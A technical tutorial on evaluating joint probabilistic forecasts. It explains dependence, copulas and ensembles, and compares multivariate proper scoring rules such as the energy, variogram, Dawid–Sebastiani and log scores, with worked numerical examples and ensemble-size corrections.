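# Evaluating whether AI systems get the dependence between uncertain outcomes right

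## What a joint prediction is and why separate probabilities do not determine it

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of something uncertain, such as tomorrow's temperature, the repayment of a loan, or the winner of an election. Weather services, banks and grid operators have long used such forecasts. AI systems now produce them too, including weather models, models of time series such as electricity demand, image classifiers, and language models asked for the chance of an event. People usually check these forecasts one outcome at a time. For example, they take the days on which a forecaster gave a town a 30% chance of rain and check whether it rained there on about 30% of them. A forecaster can pass this check for every town and still be wrong about which towns tend to get rain on the same days.

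A *marginal forecast* is a probability distribution for a single outcome. A *joint forecast* covers several outcomes and gives a probability to every combination of them. You can calculate each marginal from the joint forecast. For example, the chance of rain in one town is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which it rains there. But the marginals don't determine the joint forecast, because they leave out the *dependence*, which is how knowing one outcome changes the probabilities of the others.

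### Two events

Suppose two events A and B each have probability 0.5, and let $q$ be the probability that both happen. Then A without B and B without A each have probability $0.5-q$, and neither event happens with probability $q$, because the four probabilities must sum to 1. Any $q$ from 0 to 0.5 gives a valid joint distribution. At $q=0$ the events exclude each other, like heads and tails on one coin. At $q=0.25$ they are *independent*, like heads on two separate coins. At $q=0.5$ either both happen or neither does.

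The *conditional probability* of B given A is the probability of B once one knows that A has happened:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}.$$

Here it equals $2q$, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who learns that A has happened might conclude that B is impossible, certain, or still 50% likely, and the two marginal probabilities don't determine which.

For events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ the general limits, the Fréchet inequalities, are

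$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min(a,b).$$

The upper limit holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit holds because $P(A\text{ or }B)$, which equals $a+b-P(A\text{ and }B)$, cannot exceed 1. With $a=0.7$ and $b=0.8$, the chance of both lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and it is 0.56 if the events are independent. The chance that at least one happens lies between $\max(a,b)$ and $\min(1,a+b)$.

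For two rare events, independence puts the chance of both very near the bottom of the possible range. If one accident has a probability of two in a million and another three in a million, the chance of both can be anywhere from zero to two in a million. If the accidents are independent, it is the product of the two probabilities, six in a trillion, and the upper limit is more than 300,000 times as large.

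*Correlation* is the most familiar measure of dependence: the covariance of two quantities over the product of their standard deviations. If one codes an event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the correlation of A and B is

$$\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)-ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}},$$

which comes to $4q-1$ in the example and runs from −1 to 1. It is a summary, though, and it can mislead. Let A have probability 0.1 and B probability 0.5, and suppose A never happens without B. The dependence is then as strong, in the positive direction, as these marginals permit, yet the correlation is only 0.33. Or let $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $Y=X^2$. Knowing $X$ settles $Y$ completely, and the correlation is zero. Linear correlation is a natural measure for normally distributed risks and their close relatives, according to *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010),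 but modern risk management needs an understanding of dependence that goes beyond it.

### Ten sites

The possible error grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose ten sites, such as power stations or server halls, each fail on a given day with probability 0.1. This could happen in at least three ways. The sites may fail independently. They may share a common cause of failure, such as a power line, so that all ten fail together or none do. Or a maintenance crew may shut exactly one site each day, chosen at random.

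| | Independent failures | One common cause | Exactly one site down each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one site fails | 0.65 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of that number | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |

If the sites fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$, and the probability that all ten fail is $0.1^{10}$. An operator who needs all ten sites running does better with the common cause, because they then all run on 90% of days instead of 35%, but an operator who needs only one working site would much prefer independence.

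Even a rare shared cause of failure can make the independent calculation badly wrong. Suppose a storm with probability 0.05 takes out all ten sites, and each site otherwise fails independently just often enough to keep its overall probability of failure at 0.1. The chance that at least one site fails drops from 0.65 to about 0.45, a change an operator might not notice for a while. The chance that all ten fail rises from one in ten billion to one in twenty.

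Checking each site separately would not reveal any of this. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events with a stated probability of 0.1 should happen about 10% of the time. Each site fails on 10% of days under every arrangement, so the forecast of 0.1 is calibrated for every site.

### Which questions need the joint forecast

The mean number of failures is 1 in every column of the table because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, $E[X_1+\dots+X_n]=E[X_1]+\dots+E[X_n]$, whatever the dependence. Anyone who needs only long-run averages, such as expected total rainfall or expected total loss, can compute them from the marginals alone.

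Almost any other question about the outcomes together brings the dependence in. The spread of a sum does, because

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_1+\dots+X_n)=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

The probability that a maximum stays below some limit is also a joint probability. For example, the highest of several river levels stays below the flood wall only if all of them do. The probability that at least one event happens is one minus the probability that none do, which is again a joint probability. Choosing a portfolio of loans or power plants means choosing which outcomes to add together, so the choice depends on how those outcomes move together.

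Financial risk managers often have decent estimates of the marginal distributions but little information about how the risks depend on each other. According to *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014), modelling the dependence statistically is extremely difficult, especially when there are many risks, so managers and regulators look for the extreme values that the risk of the total could take. *Static marginal expected shortfall* (2025) still takes this approach, deriving lower and upper bounds for a measure of systemic risk, the expected loss of one firm when the system as a whole does badly. Such bounds avoid unsupported assumptions about the dependence, but as the table shows, they can be very wide.

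Weather forecasting has the same problem. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) lists uses for which marginals are not enough: winter road maintenance needs joint forecasts of temperature and precipitation, air traffic control needs forecasts of whole wind fields, and flood warnings need forecasts of how the weather will develop over space and time.

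Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, give a decision problem in which one can watch the dependence turn into money. A manager runs a network of solar plants. One day ahead, the manager must decide which plants to shut for maintenance and how much electricity to promise for each period. Let $a_i$ be 1 if plant $i$ runs and 0 if not, with at most $M$ plants running, let $p_{it}$ be the uncertain output of plant $i$ in period $t$, and let $s_t$ be the promise. The manager maximises

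$$E\Big[\sum_t\Big(s_t-\lambda\max\big(0,\;s_t-\sum_i a_i p_{it}\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Each promised unit earns 1, and each promised unit that is not produced costs a fine $\lambda>1$. Promising slightly more earns a little for certain but costs $\lambda$ times as much whenever production falls short, so the best promise is the one with a $1/\lambda$ chance of a shortfall. With $\lambda=10$, that is the 10th percentile of *total* production, which the plants' separate forecasts do not determine.

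Suppose two plants each deliver 1 unit with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and $\lambda=10$. If clouds reach them independently, both fail with probability 0.04, so a promise of 1 unit has an expected profit of $1-10\times0.04=0.6$, which is the best available. If the same clouds cover both plants, both fail with probability 0.2, so the same promise has an expected profit of $1-10\times0.2=-1$, and the manager should promise nothing. A manager who has perfect marginals but wrongly assumes independence expects to earn 0.6 and on average loses 1. Similarly, a manager who can run only two of three such plants should choose two that don't share clouds, but the three marginal forecasts of 0.8 don't show which two those are.

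### Scenarios and copulas

Forecasters usually express a joint forecast as an *ensemble*, a set of sampled scenarios, each with a value for every outcome. They seldom write it as a formula. Weather centres make an ensemble by running their model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The case study by Schefzik and colleagues uses a 50-member ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

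A toy ensemble for tonight's temperature in two towns has three members. The values are −2, 1 and 4 °C for Town 1 and −1, 2 and 5 °C for Town 2. They must still be paired, one from each town, to form the three members.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched forecast (Town 1, Town 2) | −2, −1 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Crossed forecast (Town 1, Town 2) | −2, 5 | 1, 2 | 4, −1 |

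In both forecasts, each town has a one-in-three chance of frost. The chance of frost in both towns at once is one in three under the matched forecast and zero under the crossed one. That difference matters to a road authority with only one gritting lorry.

Now replace each temperature by its rank within its town. The matched forecast becomes (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and the crossed one (1,3), (2,2), (3,1). The temperatures have gone and the pairing is left. That remainder is, in essence, the *copula*: the part of a joint distribution that remains when one takes the marginals out. Sklar's theorem of 1959 makes the idea exact. Let $F$ be the joint cumulative distribution function, so that $F(y_1,\dots,y_L)$ is the probability that every outcome $l$ is at most $y_l$, and let $F_1,\dots,F_L$ be the marginal ones. Then there is a copula $C$ with

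$$F(y_1,\dots,y_L)=C\big(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_L(y_L)\big).$$

$C$ is itself a joint distribution function whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. It is unique if the outcomes' own marginals are continuous. Independence corresponds to $C(u,v)=uv$, the strongest positive dependence to $\min(u,v)$, and the strongest negative dependence to $\max(0,u+v-1)$. The last two are the Fréchet limits again.

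The theorem also works in the other direction, so any copula can be combined with any set of marginals. This makes joint forecasts easier to build, but it also means a forecast can have good marginals and the wrong dependence. Raw weather ensembles have systematic errors, so forecasters correct them statistically, often separately for each variable, place and hour. Schefzik and colleagues show the effect on temperature and pressure in Berlin and Hamburg. In the raw ensemble, scenarios that were warm in Berlin tended to be warm in Hamburg too. Fresh samples from the separately corrected distributions had better marginals but lost this link. Schefzik and colleagues restore the link by putting the corrected values back into the rank order of the raw ensemble, which assumes that the raw model had the dependence right. A full forecast of five variables on a 500 by 500 grid, at ten heights and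 72 lead times, has 900 million outcomes, which is too many for anyone to check the pairings by eye.

### Scoring one outcome at a time

To compare forecasters one needs a *scoring rule*, a function $S(P,y)$ that gives a penalty when the forecast was the distribution $P$ and the outcome was $y$. (Some authors flip the sign. Here lower is always better.) Write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected penalty when outcomes really follow $Q$. The rule is *proper* if

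$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all }P\text{ and }Q,$$

so that no forecast does better on average than the truth. It is *strictly proper* if only the truth does that well. With a proper rule a forecaster has nothing to gain by shading the numbers, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain. In practice one averages the penalties over many cases and prefers the forecaster with the lower average.

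A scoring rule can easily fail to be proper. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). A forecaster who honestly states 0.7 has an expected penalty of $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$, while one who claims certainty of rain has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so this rule rewards overconfidence.

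Squaring the distance repairs this. The *Brier score*, from 1950, is

$$S(p,y)=(p-y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 or 0. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest exactly at $p=q$. The honest 0.7 now scores 0.21 and the false certainty 0.30.

The *log score* is

$$S(P,y)=-\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability, or for a continuous quantity the probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. It too is strictly proper. It is also much harsher on confident mistakes: an event that happens after a forecast of 0.01 costs 4.6 (with natural logarithms), and after a forecast of zero the penalty is infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

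For a marginal forecast of a number, such as a temperature, the usual choice is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx .$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the observation is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. For each threshold $x$ the integrand is a Brier score for the question "will it be at most $x$?", and the CRPS adds these up over all thresholds, a reading that Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, spell out. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and its unit is that of the forecast quantity. For an ensemble $x_1,\dots,x_m$ one can compute it directly, with a formula that Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give for their software:

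$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1m\sum_i|x_i-y|-\frac1{2m^2}\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j| .$$

Suppose the temperature in Town 1 turns out to be 2 °C. The town's forecast members, −2, 1 and 4, are off by 4, 1 and 2 degrees, a mean of 2.33. Subtracting the second term, 1.33, which accounts for the spread among the members, gives a CRPS of 1.0 °C.

A common way to score a forecast of many outcomes is to compute the CRPS for each and take the average. If Town 2 turns out to have 3 °C, its CRPS is also 1.0, and so is the average over both towns. But that calculation never used the pairing. The matched and crossed forecasts both score 1.0, and they would tie on any other night as well. In general the average

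$$\bar S(F,y)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}S(F_i,y_i)$$

contains the joint forecast $F$ only through its marginals $F_1,\dots,F_d$. Two forecasts with the same marginals get the same score on every possible observation, so more data cannot separate them. The same holds for averages of Brier or log scores over separate outcomes. Such an average is still proper, since the true joint distribution attains the minimum, but so does every wrong joint distribution with the right marginals. Telling them apart takes a score for the whole vector of outcomes.

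To measure what this costs in the solar problem, Marcotte and colleagues fitted a forecasting model to real solar data and treated its joint distribution as the truth. They then shuffled each variable's values across the sampled scenarios, which breaks the correlations but leaves every marginal intact. With at most 50 plants running and a fine of 10, planning on the shuffled forecast cut profit by 2.3%. They also computed the CRPS's statistical power, the probability that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the flaw. The power was 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate, on the solar data and on air-pollution and electricity data. When they instead added a small constant to every solar value, an error in the marginals that cut profit by 5.1%, the power was 1.0. A harsher fine or more closely linked plants could change the size of the loss from shuffling a good deal, but not the power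 of 0.05, which follows from the CRPS formula.

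## Scoring rules for joint forecasts

Forecasters mostly use four scores for vectors of outcomes: the log score, the Dawid–Sebastiani score, the energy score and the variogram score. All four are proper, but they need different inputs, and two of them give some wrong joint forecasts the same expected score as the true distribution, so collecting more data doesn't help to distinguish them.

In the formulas below, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_d)$ is the vector of observed values for $d$ outcomes. An ensemble has $m$ members $x_1,\dots,x_m$, which are also vectors, and $x_{k,i}$ is the value of outcome $i$ in member $k$.

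### The log score

The log score carries over to several outcomes without any change:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y)=-\log f(y),$$

where $f$ is the joint density of the forecast $F$ or, for yes-or-no events, the probability of the combination that occurred. One can split a joint density into a marginal and a conditional part, so for two outcomes

$$-\log f(y_1,y_2)=-\log f_1(y_1)-\log f(y_2\mid y_1).$$

The first term is the ordinary score for the first outcome. The second is the score for the second outcome given the first, so it reflects the dependence the model forecasts between them. A model that generates a sequence one step at a time already uses such conditional probabilities, so the sum of its log scores over the steps is the joint log score.

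Suppose two events each have probability 0.5, and both happen. A forecast that they are independent gave this outcome a probability of 0.25, so its penalty is $-\log 0.25=1.39$. A forecast that they always go together gave it 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. If only one of the events happens, the first forecast's penalty is still 1.39, but the second's is infinite because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.

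The log score is strictly proper for distributions that have a density, so in principle any error in the dependence worsens the expected score. Minimising it over a model's parameters is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way of fitting statistical models. Pic and colleagues note that the score counts only the density at the exact observed point, so a forecast gets no credit for probability placed close by. They also note that the score is very sensitive to outliers and that minimising it can produce forecasts that are too wide.

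A more practical obstacle is that an ensemble has no density. The matched ensemble for the two towns puts a third of the probability on each of its three points and none anywhere else. If the observed temperatures are 2 and 3 °C, no member fits exactly, so both the matched and the crossed ensemble get an infinite penalty. One way around this is *kernel density estimation*, which spreads each member out into a small hill of probability and adds up the hills. Jordan and colleagues warn that when the outcome falls at the edge of the ensemble, the score can depend heavily on the width of the hills, and that this problem gets worse with several outcomes.

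### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

A simpler way to get a density from an ensemble is to assume a multivariate normal distribution. Its mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ determine it completely. ($\Sigma$ has the variances of the outcomes on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else.) Doubling the log score of this distribution and dropping the constant gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score:

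$$\mathrm{DSS}(F,y)=\log\det\Sigma+(y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

The first term penalizes a spread-out forecast. The determinant is small if the variances are small, and also if the outcomes are strongly correlated, because the probability then lies close to a line. The second term is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* between the observation and the mean. It gives a deviation more weight if the forecast had little spread in that direction.

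Suppose two outcomes both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation is (1, 1). A forecast with zero correlation scores $0+2=2$. A forecast with correlation 0.8 scores $\log 0.36+0.4/0.36=-1.02+1.11=0.09$, which is better because lower scores are better. If the observation is (1, −1) instead, the first forecast still scores 2 and the second scores $-1.02+10=8.98$. Forecasting the strong correlation therefore improves the score by 1.91 when the outcomes deviate in the same direction and worsens it by 6.98 when they deviate in opposite directions.

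The Dawid–Sebastiani score of an ensemble is computed from its sample mean and sample covariance matrix. The score is defined and proper for all forecasts with finite variances, including non-normal ones. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) points out that it isn't strictly proper, because it only evaluates the mean and the covariance matrix. In the earlier example, $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $Y=X^2$. A forecast with the correct joint distribution has the same means, variances and (zero) covariance as one that has the correct marginals but makes $X$ and $Y$ independent, so the two get equal scores on every observation.

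### The energy score, worked by hand

The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors by replacing absolute differences with distances. Gneiting and Raftery proposed it in 2007:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(F,y)=E\lVert X-y\rVert^{\beta}-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<2.$$

$X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is ordinary straight-line distance. The usual choice is $\beta=1$, and for an ensemble the score is then

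$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac1m\sum_k\lVert x_k-y\rVert-\frac1{2m^2}\sum_k\sum_l\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert .$$

The matched and crossed forecasts for the two towns tied on the average CRPS. With an observation of (2, 3) their members lie at these distances from it:

| | Matched | Distance | Crossed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | (−2, −1) | 5.66 | (−2, 5) | 4.47 |
| Member 2 | (1, 2) | 1.41 | (1, 2) | 1.41 |
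| Member 3 | (4, 5) | 2.83 | (4, −1) | 4.47 |
| Mean | | 3.30 | | 3.45 |

In member 1 of the matched forecast, both towns are 4 degrees too cold, so its distance from the observed outcome is $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}=5.66$. The second term of the score uses the distances between members, which are 4.24, 4.24 and 8.49 in both forecasts. The double sum includes each pair twice, so it comes to 33.9, and dividing by $2m^2=18$ gives 1.89. The matched forecast therefore scores $3.30-1.89=1.41$ and the crossed one $3.45-1.89=1.57$.

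The two forecasts no longer tie, but one night isn't enough to tell which is right. If the temperatures had been 4 and −1 °C, exactly matching a member of the crossed forecast, the matched forecast would have scored 3.53 and the crossed one 2.36. A proper score guarantees only that the correct forecast does at least as well as any other on average over many nights. The gap of 0.16 on the first night is rather small for two forecasts that differ completely in how they relate the two towns' temperatures. The next section covers how much such gaps matter in practice.

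The energy score is strictly proper for every $\beta$ between 0 and 2, provided the distributions have a finite moment of order $\beta$. A small $\beta$ helps with quantities so prone to extremes that their mean doesn't exist. Pic and colleagues note that at $\beta=2$ the score becomes the squared distance between the forecast mean and the observation. It then ignores the forecast's spread and the dependence between outcomes.

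The energy score also depends on the units of the outcomes. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, multiplying all outcomes by a constant $c$ multiplies the score by $c^\beta$, so changing from metres to kilometres throughout doesn't change the ranking of forecasters. But when the outcomes are different quantities, one can dominate the score. If one outcome is temperature in degrees and another is air pressure in pascals, a pressure error of 200 far outweighs a temperature error of 2, and the score depends almost entirely on the pressure forecast. Dividing each outcome by its typical spread avoids this, but the user has to choose to do so.

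### The variogram score

In 2015 the energy score was the only commonly used score that worked for ensembles, and its ability to detect wrong correlations was limited. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, give this as their reason for proposing another. They took the idea from geostatistics, where a *variogram* describes how much the values at two places typically differ. Their score compares the observed difference between each pair of outcomes with the difference that the forecast led one to expect:

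$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

For an ensemble, the expected value is the mean of $|x_{k,i}-x_{k,j}|^p$ over the members. The power $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1. The weights $w_{ij}$ are often all 1, but when the outcomes are at different locations, distant pairs can be given less weight because their differences contain more noise than information about dependence.

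On the night when the towns recorded 2 and 3 °C, their temperatures differed by 1 degree. In the matched forecast they differ by 1 degree in every member, so with $p=1$ its score is zero, the best possible. In the crossed forecast the differences are 7, 1 and 5, with a mean of 4.33, and the score is $2\times(1-4.33)^2=22.2$. (The factor of 2 appears because the double sum counts each pair in both orders.) With $p=0.5$, the matched forecast scores 0 and the crossed forecast scores 1.85. The same re-pairing changed the energy score by only about a tenth.

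A flawed forecast can still get a perfect variogram score. Adding 10 degrees to both towns in every member of the matched forecast leaves its variogram score at zero, because the differences between the towns don't change, but raises its energy score from 1.41 to 10.84. The variogram score also doesn't depend on the sign of the differences, so a forecast in which Town 1 is always one degree warmer than Town 2 ties with one in which it is always one degree colder. And because the score uses only the mean of $|X_i-X_j|^p$, at $p=1$ a forecast that the towns always differ by 1 degree ties with a forecast that they differ by 0 or 2 degrees with equal probability.

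The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It is proper only when the marginals have finite moments of order $2p$, a condition stated in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022).

Both this score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score also miss any dependence that doesn't show up in pairs. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and coded 0 and 1, and a third value is 1 exactly when the coins differ, then any two of the three values are independent but together determine the third. A forecaster who knows this rule and one who predicts three independent fair coins agree on the means, the variances, the covariances and the expected difference of each pair, so they tie on both scores at every toss. The energy score separates them, with expected values of 0.530 for the forecaster who knows the rule and 0.561 for the other. The gap is wider under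 the log score, with penalties of $\log4=1.39$ and $\log8=2.08$.

### Inputs and costs

| Score | Input | Strictly proper | Operations for $m$ members and $d$ outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | Joint density or probability | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | Mean and covariance matrix | No | About $md^2+d^3$ |
| Energy | Samples | Yes | About $dm^2$, or $dm$ with a shortcut |
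| Variogram | Samples | No | About $md^2$ |

Most people use the energy and variogram scores because forecasts usually come as ensembles. The energy score works well for long vectors because the computation it requires grows only in proportion to their length, $d$. For one variable on a 500 by 500 grid, the variogram score would require comparing about 31 billion pairs of grid points, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score would require inverting a matrix with 250,000 rows.

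Large ensembles are the expensive case for the energy score, since it compares every member with every other. Marcotte and colleagues also use a shortcut. They compare each member of the first half of the sample with just one member of the second half:

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert x_k-y\rVert-\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m/2}\lVert x_k-x_{k+m/2}\rVert .$$

With 100 members, this takes 50 comparisons between members instead of 4,950. The second term is still correct on average, but it is noisier because it uses fewer comparisons.

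### Small ensembles and fair scores

The ensemble formulas so far treat the $m$ members as if they were the whole forecast distribution. Often, though, one wants to judge the system that produced the members, and then a small $m$ biases the score. In the double sum of the energy score, $m$ of the $m^2$ terms compare a member with itself and are zero. On average this makes the spread term too small by a factor of $(m-1)/m$. The remedy is to leave those terms out of the count:

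$$\mathrm{ES}_{\text{fair}}=\frac1m\sum_k\lVert x_k-y\rVert-\frac1{2m(m-1)}\sum_k\sum_l\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert .$$

*STIPP* (2026), a study of weather forecasts over the French Alps, uses this version and the corresponding version of the CRPS, so that the scores approximate those of an infinitely large ensemble. For the two towns, the fair energy scores are 0.47 for the matched forecast and 0.62 for the crossed one. The difference is the same as before because the two ensembles have the same spread.

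If an ensemble's $m$ members are independent draws from the true distribution, the expected energy score under the plain formula is $1+1/m$ times that of the distribution itself, so it is 10% worse with 10 members and 2% worse with 50. This bias is not negligible compared with the improvements researchers report. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, changed how forecast scenarios pair the values from different German weather stations, and the energy score improved by 1.08 to 2.02% over the strongest competing methods. The ensembles compared were of equal size. If their sizes had differed, the plain formula could have hidden a gain of that size or shown one that did not exist.

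The variogram score has a similar bias. The ensemble's mean difference for a pair is an estimate of the expected difference, and squaring adds the variance of that estimate to the expected score. Subtracting the pair's weight times the sample variance of $|x_{k,i}-x_{k,j}|^p$, divided by $m$, for each pair corrects this.

A *fair* score is one whose expected value is best when the ensemble members come from the same distribution as the observation, whereas propriety concerns a stated distribution. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, explain the difference using the log score of a normal distribution fitted to an ensemble forecast of a single outcome. With only 5 members drawn from the true distribution, the average score is almost 40% worse than that of the distribution itself. Without a correction, the log score favours ensembles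 with too much spread and the CRPS favours ensembles with too little, so a team that tunes a small ensemble with either score will get the spread wrong.

The bias can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Siegert and colleagues compared European summer temperature forecasts for 1981 to 2010 from System4, a seasonal forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with an ensemble of temperatures observed in other years. Under the standard log score, the 29-member ensemble of observed temperatures beat a 10-member System4 ensemble, but System4 was better at every ensemble size under the corrected score.

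They don't recommend correcting the score in every case. For someone who will only ever receive a 10-member forecast and will fit a normal distribution to it, the uncorrected score measures how good a forecast 10 members can give. The correction is for developers who test a system with few members before running it with many, and for comparisons between ensembles of different sizes. It assumes that the members are independent draws. Statistical correction of the ensemble itself can make its members depend on each other, which makes the right adjustment to the score hard to work out.

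### How many members a covariance matrix needs

With several outcomes the bias of the log score grows quickly. Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, worked it out for forecasters who fit a multivariate normal distribution to the ensemble. If the members come from the true distribution, and that distribution is normal, the expected log score exceeds the ideal one by approximately

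$$\frac{d(d+3)}{4m}$$

when $m$ is large. The numerator makes sense if one counts what the forecaster must estimate: $d$ means and $d(d+1)/2$ variances and covariances, or $d(d+3)/2$ numbers in all. The excess is that count divided by $2m$. By this approximation, keeping the excess at 0.1 takes 25 members for two outcomes, 325 for ten and almost 26,000 for a hundred.

The same derivation gives a fair version. With $\bar x$ and $S$ for the ensemble's mean and covariance matrix, it is

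$$\tfrac d2\log2\pi+\tfrac12\log\det S+\frac{m-d-2}{2(m-1)}(y-\bar x)^{\top}S^{-1}(y-\bar x)-\tfrac12 c_{m,d},$$

$$c_{m,d}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\psi\Big(\frac{m-i}{2}\Big)-d\log\frac{m-1}{2}+\frac dm .$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Sampling error in $S$ inflates the Mahalanobis term, so the correction shrinks that term and then subtracts a number that depends only on $m$ and $d$. The correction requires more than $d+2$ members.

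Leutbecher and Baran tried this on 91 real forecasts from autumn 2023, each with 100 members, by scoring subsets of 8 or more members. For temperatures at four points about 1,000 km apart, the six-day forecast with all 100 members had a better uncorrected log score than the two-day forecast with 12, even though weather is harder to predict six days ahead. For wind at six heights (12 outcomes), the uncorrected score of the two-day forecasts was 68.8 points worse with 16 members than with 100. Under the fair score, the difference was 0.2. The ensembles often departed clearly from a normal distribution, especially at longer lead times. The correction was somewhat less exact in those cases but still removed most of the effect of ensemble size.

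They also simulated two outcomes with a true correlation of 0.9. All the ensembles had correct marginals, and their correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. The average log score was best at the true correlation when ensembles had 100 members, but at a weaker correlation when they had 6 or 12. A developer who relied on it with these smaller ensembles would have preferred a system that understates the dependence. The fair score was best at 0.9 with 6 members.

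The correction can't help when the number of outcomes $d$ is at least the number of members $m$. The members' deviations from their mean span at most $m-1$ dimensions, so the ensemble has no spread in some combination of outcomes. The covariance matrix then has zero determinant and no inverse, and neither the Dawid–Sebastiani score nor the log score of a fitted normal is defined. The two-town example has this problem even with three members for two outcomes, because the three points in each forecast happen to lie on a line.

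According to Wilks (2020), in *Regularized Dawid–Sebastiani score for multivariate ensemble forecasts*, this is mostly why people have used the Dawid–Sebastiani score so little. His remedy is to estimate the inverse of the correlation matrix with the *graphical lasso*. Given the ensemble's correlation matrix $R$, this procedure looks for the positive definite matrix $\Theta$ that maximises

$$\log\det\Theta-\operatorname{tr}(R\Theta)-\lambda\sum_{i,j}|\Theta_{ij}| .$$

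The first two terms measure how well $\Theta$ fits the ensemble if the data are normal. The last is a penalty that pushes entries of $\Theta$ to zero. For normal data, a zero means that the two corresponding outcomes are independent given all the others. The estimated $\Theta$ always has an inverse, even when the ensemble has fewer members than outcomes, and it varies less from one small ensemble to the next.

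The regularised score is then the Dawid–Sebastiani formula with the estimated inverse matrix $\Theta$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$. With it, Lakatos could score 50-member forecasts of wind speed at 129 stations, for which the ordinary score doesn't exist. However, the regularised score evaluates a smoothed version of the ensemble's dependence. If $\lambda$ is large enough, all the links between outcomes disappear from $\Theta$ and the score no longer tests the dependence. Even a moderate $\lambda$ weakens the guarantee of propriety, since a forecast whose covariances are right only after the smoothing can beat one whose covariances were right before it. Lakatos set $\lambda$ to 0.02 for every method and forecast, so that no method could gain from a penalty chosen to suit it.

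## How strongly the scores react to a wrong correlation

With a proper score, the true distribution does best on average, but a badly wrong forecast may do only slightly worse. The gap can be very small for errors in correlation, and a smaller gap usually means an evaluator needs more observations to detect the error.

### Perfect correlation forecast as independence

Suppose two quantities are standard normal and always equal, so the observation is $(Z,Z)$. One forecaster knows this, while another has both marginals right but treats the quantities as independent.

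The first forecaster's ensemble members have the form $(W,W)$ and lie at a distance of $\sqrt2\,|W-Z|$ from the observation. $W-Z$ is normal with variance 2, so its mean absolute value is $2/\sqrt\pi=1.128$, and the mean distance is 1.596. Two members are just as far from each other on average. The expected energy score is therefore

$$1.596-\tfrac12\times1.596=0.798.$$

For the second forecaster, the two components of $X-Y$ each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1 because both contain $Z$. This covariance matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the distance to the observation has the same distribution as $\sqrt{3A^2+B^2}$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent standard normal variables. Its mean is 1.743. Two members of this forecast differ by independent amounts with variance 2 in each component, which gives a mean distance of $\sqrt\pi=1.772$. The expected score is

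$$1.743-\tfrac12\times1.772=0.857,$$

or 7.4% worse than the correct forecast. The independent forecast's members lie 0.147 farther from the observation on average, but they also lie farther from each other, and the second term of the score rewards that. It cancels 0.088 of the 0.147.

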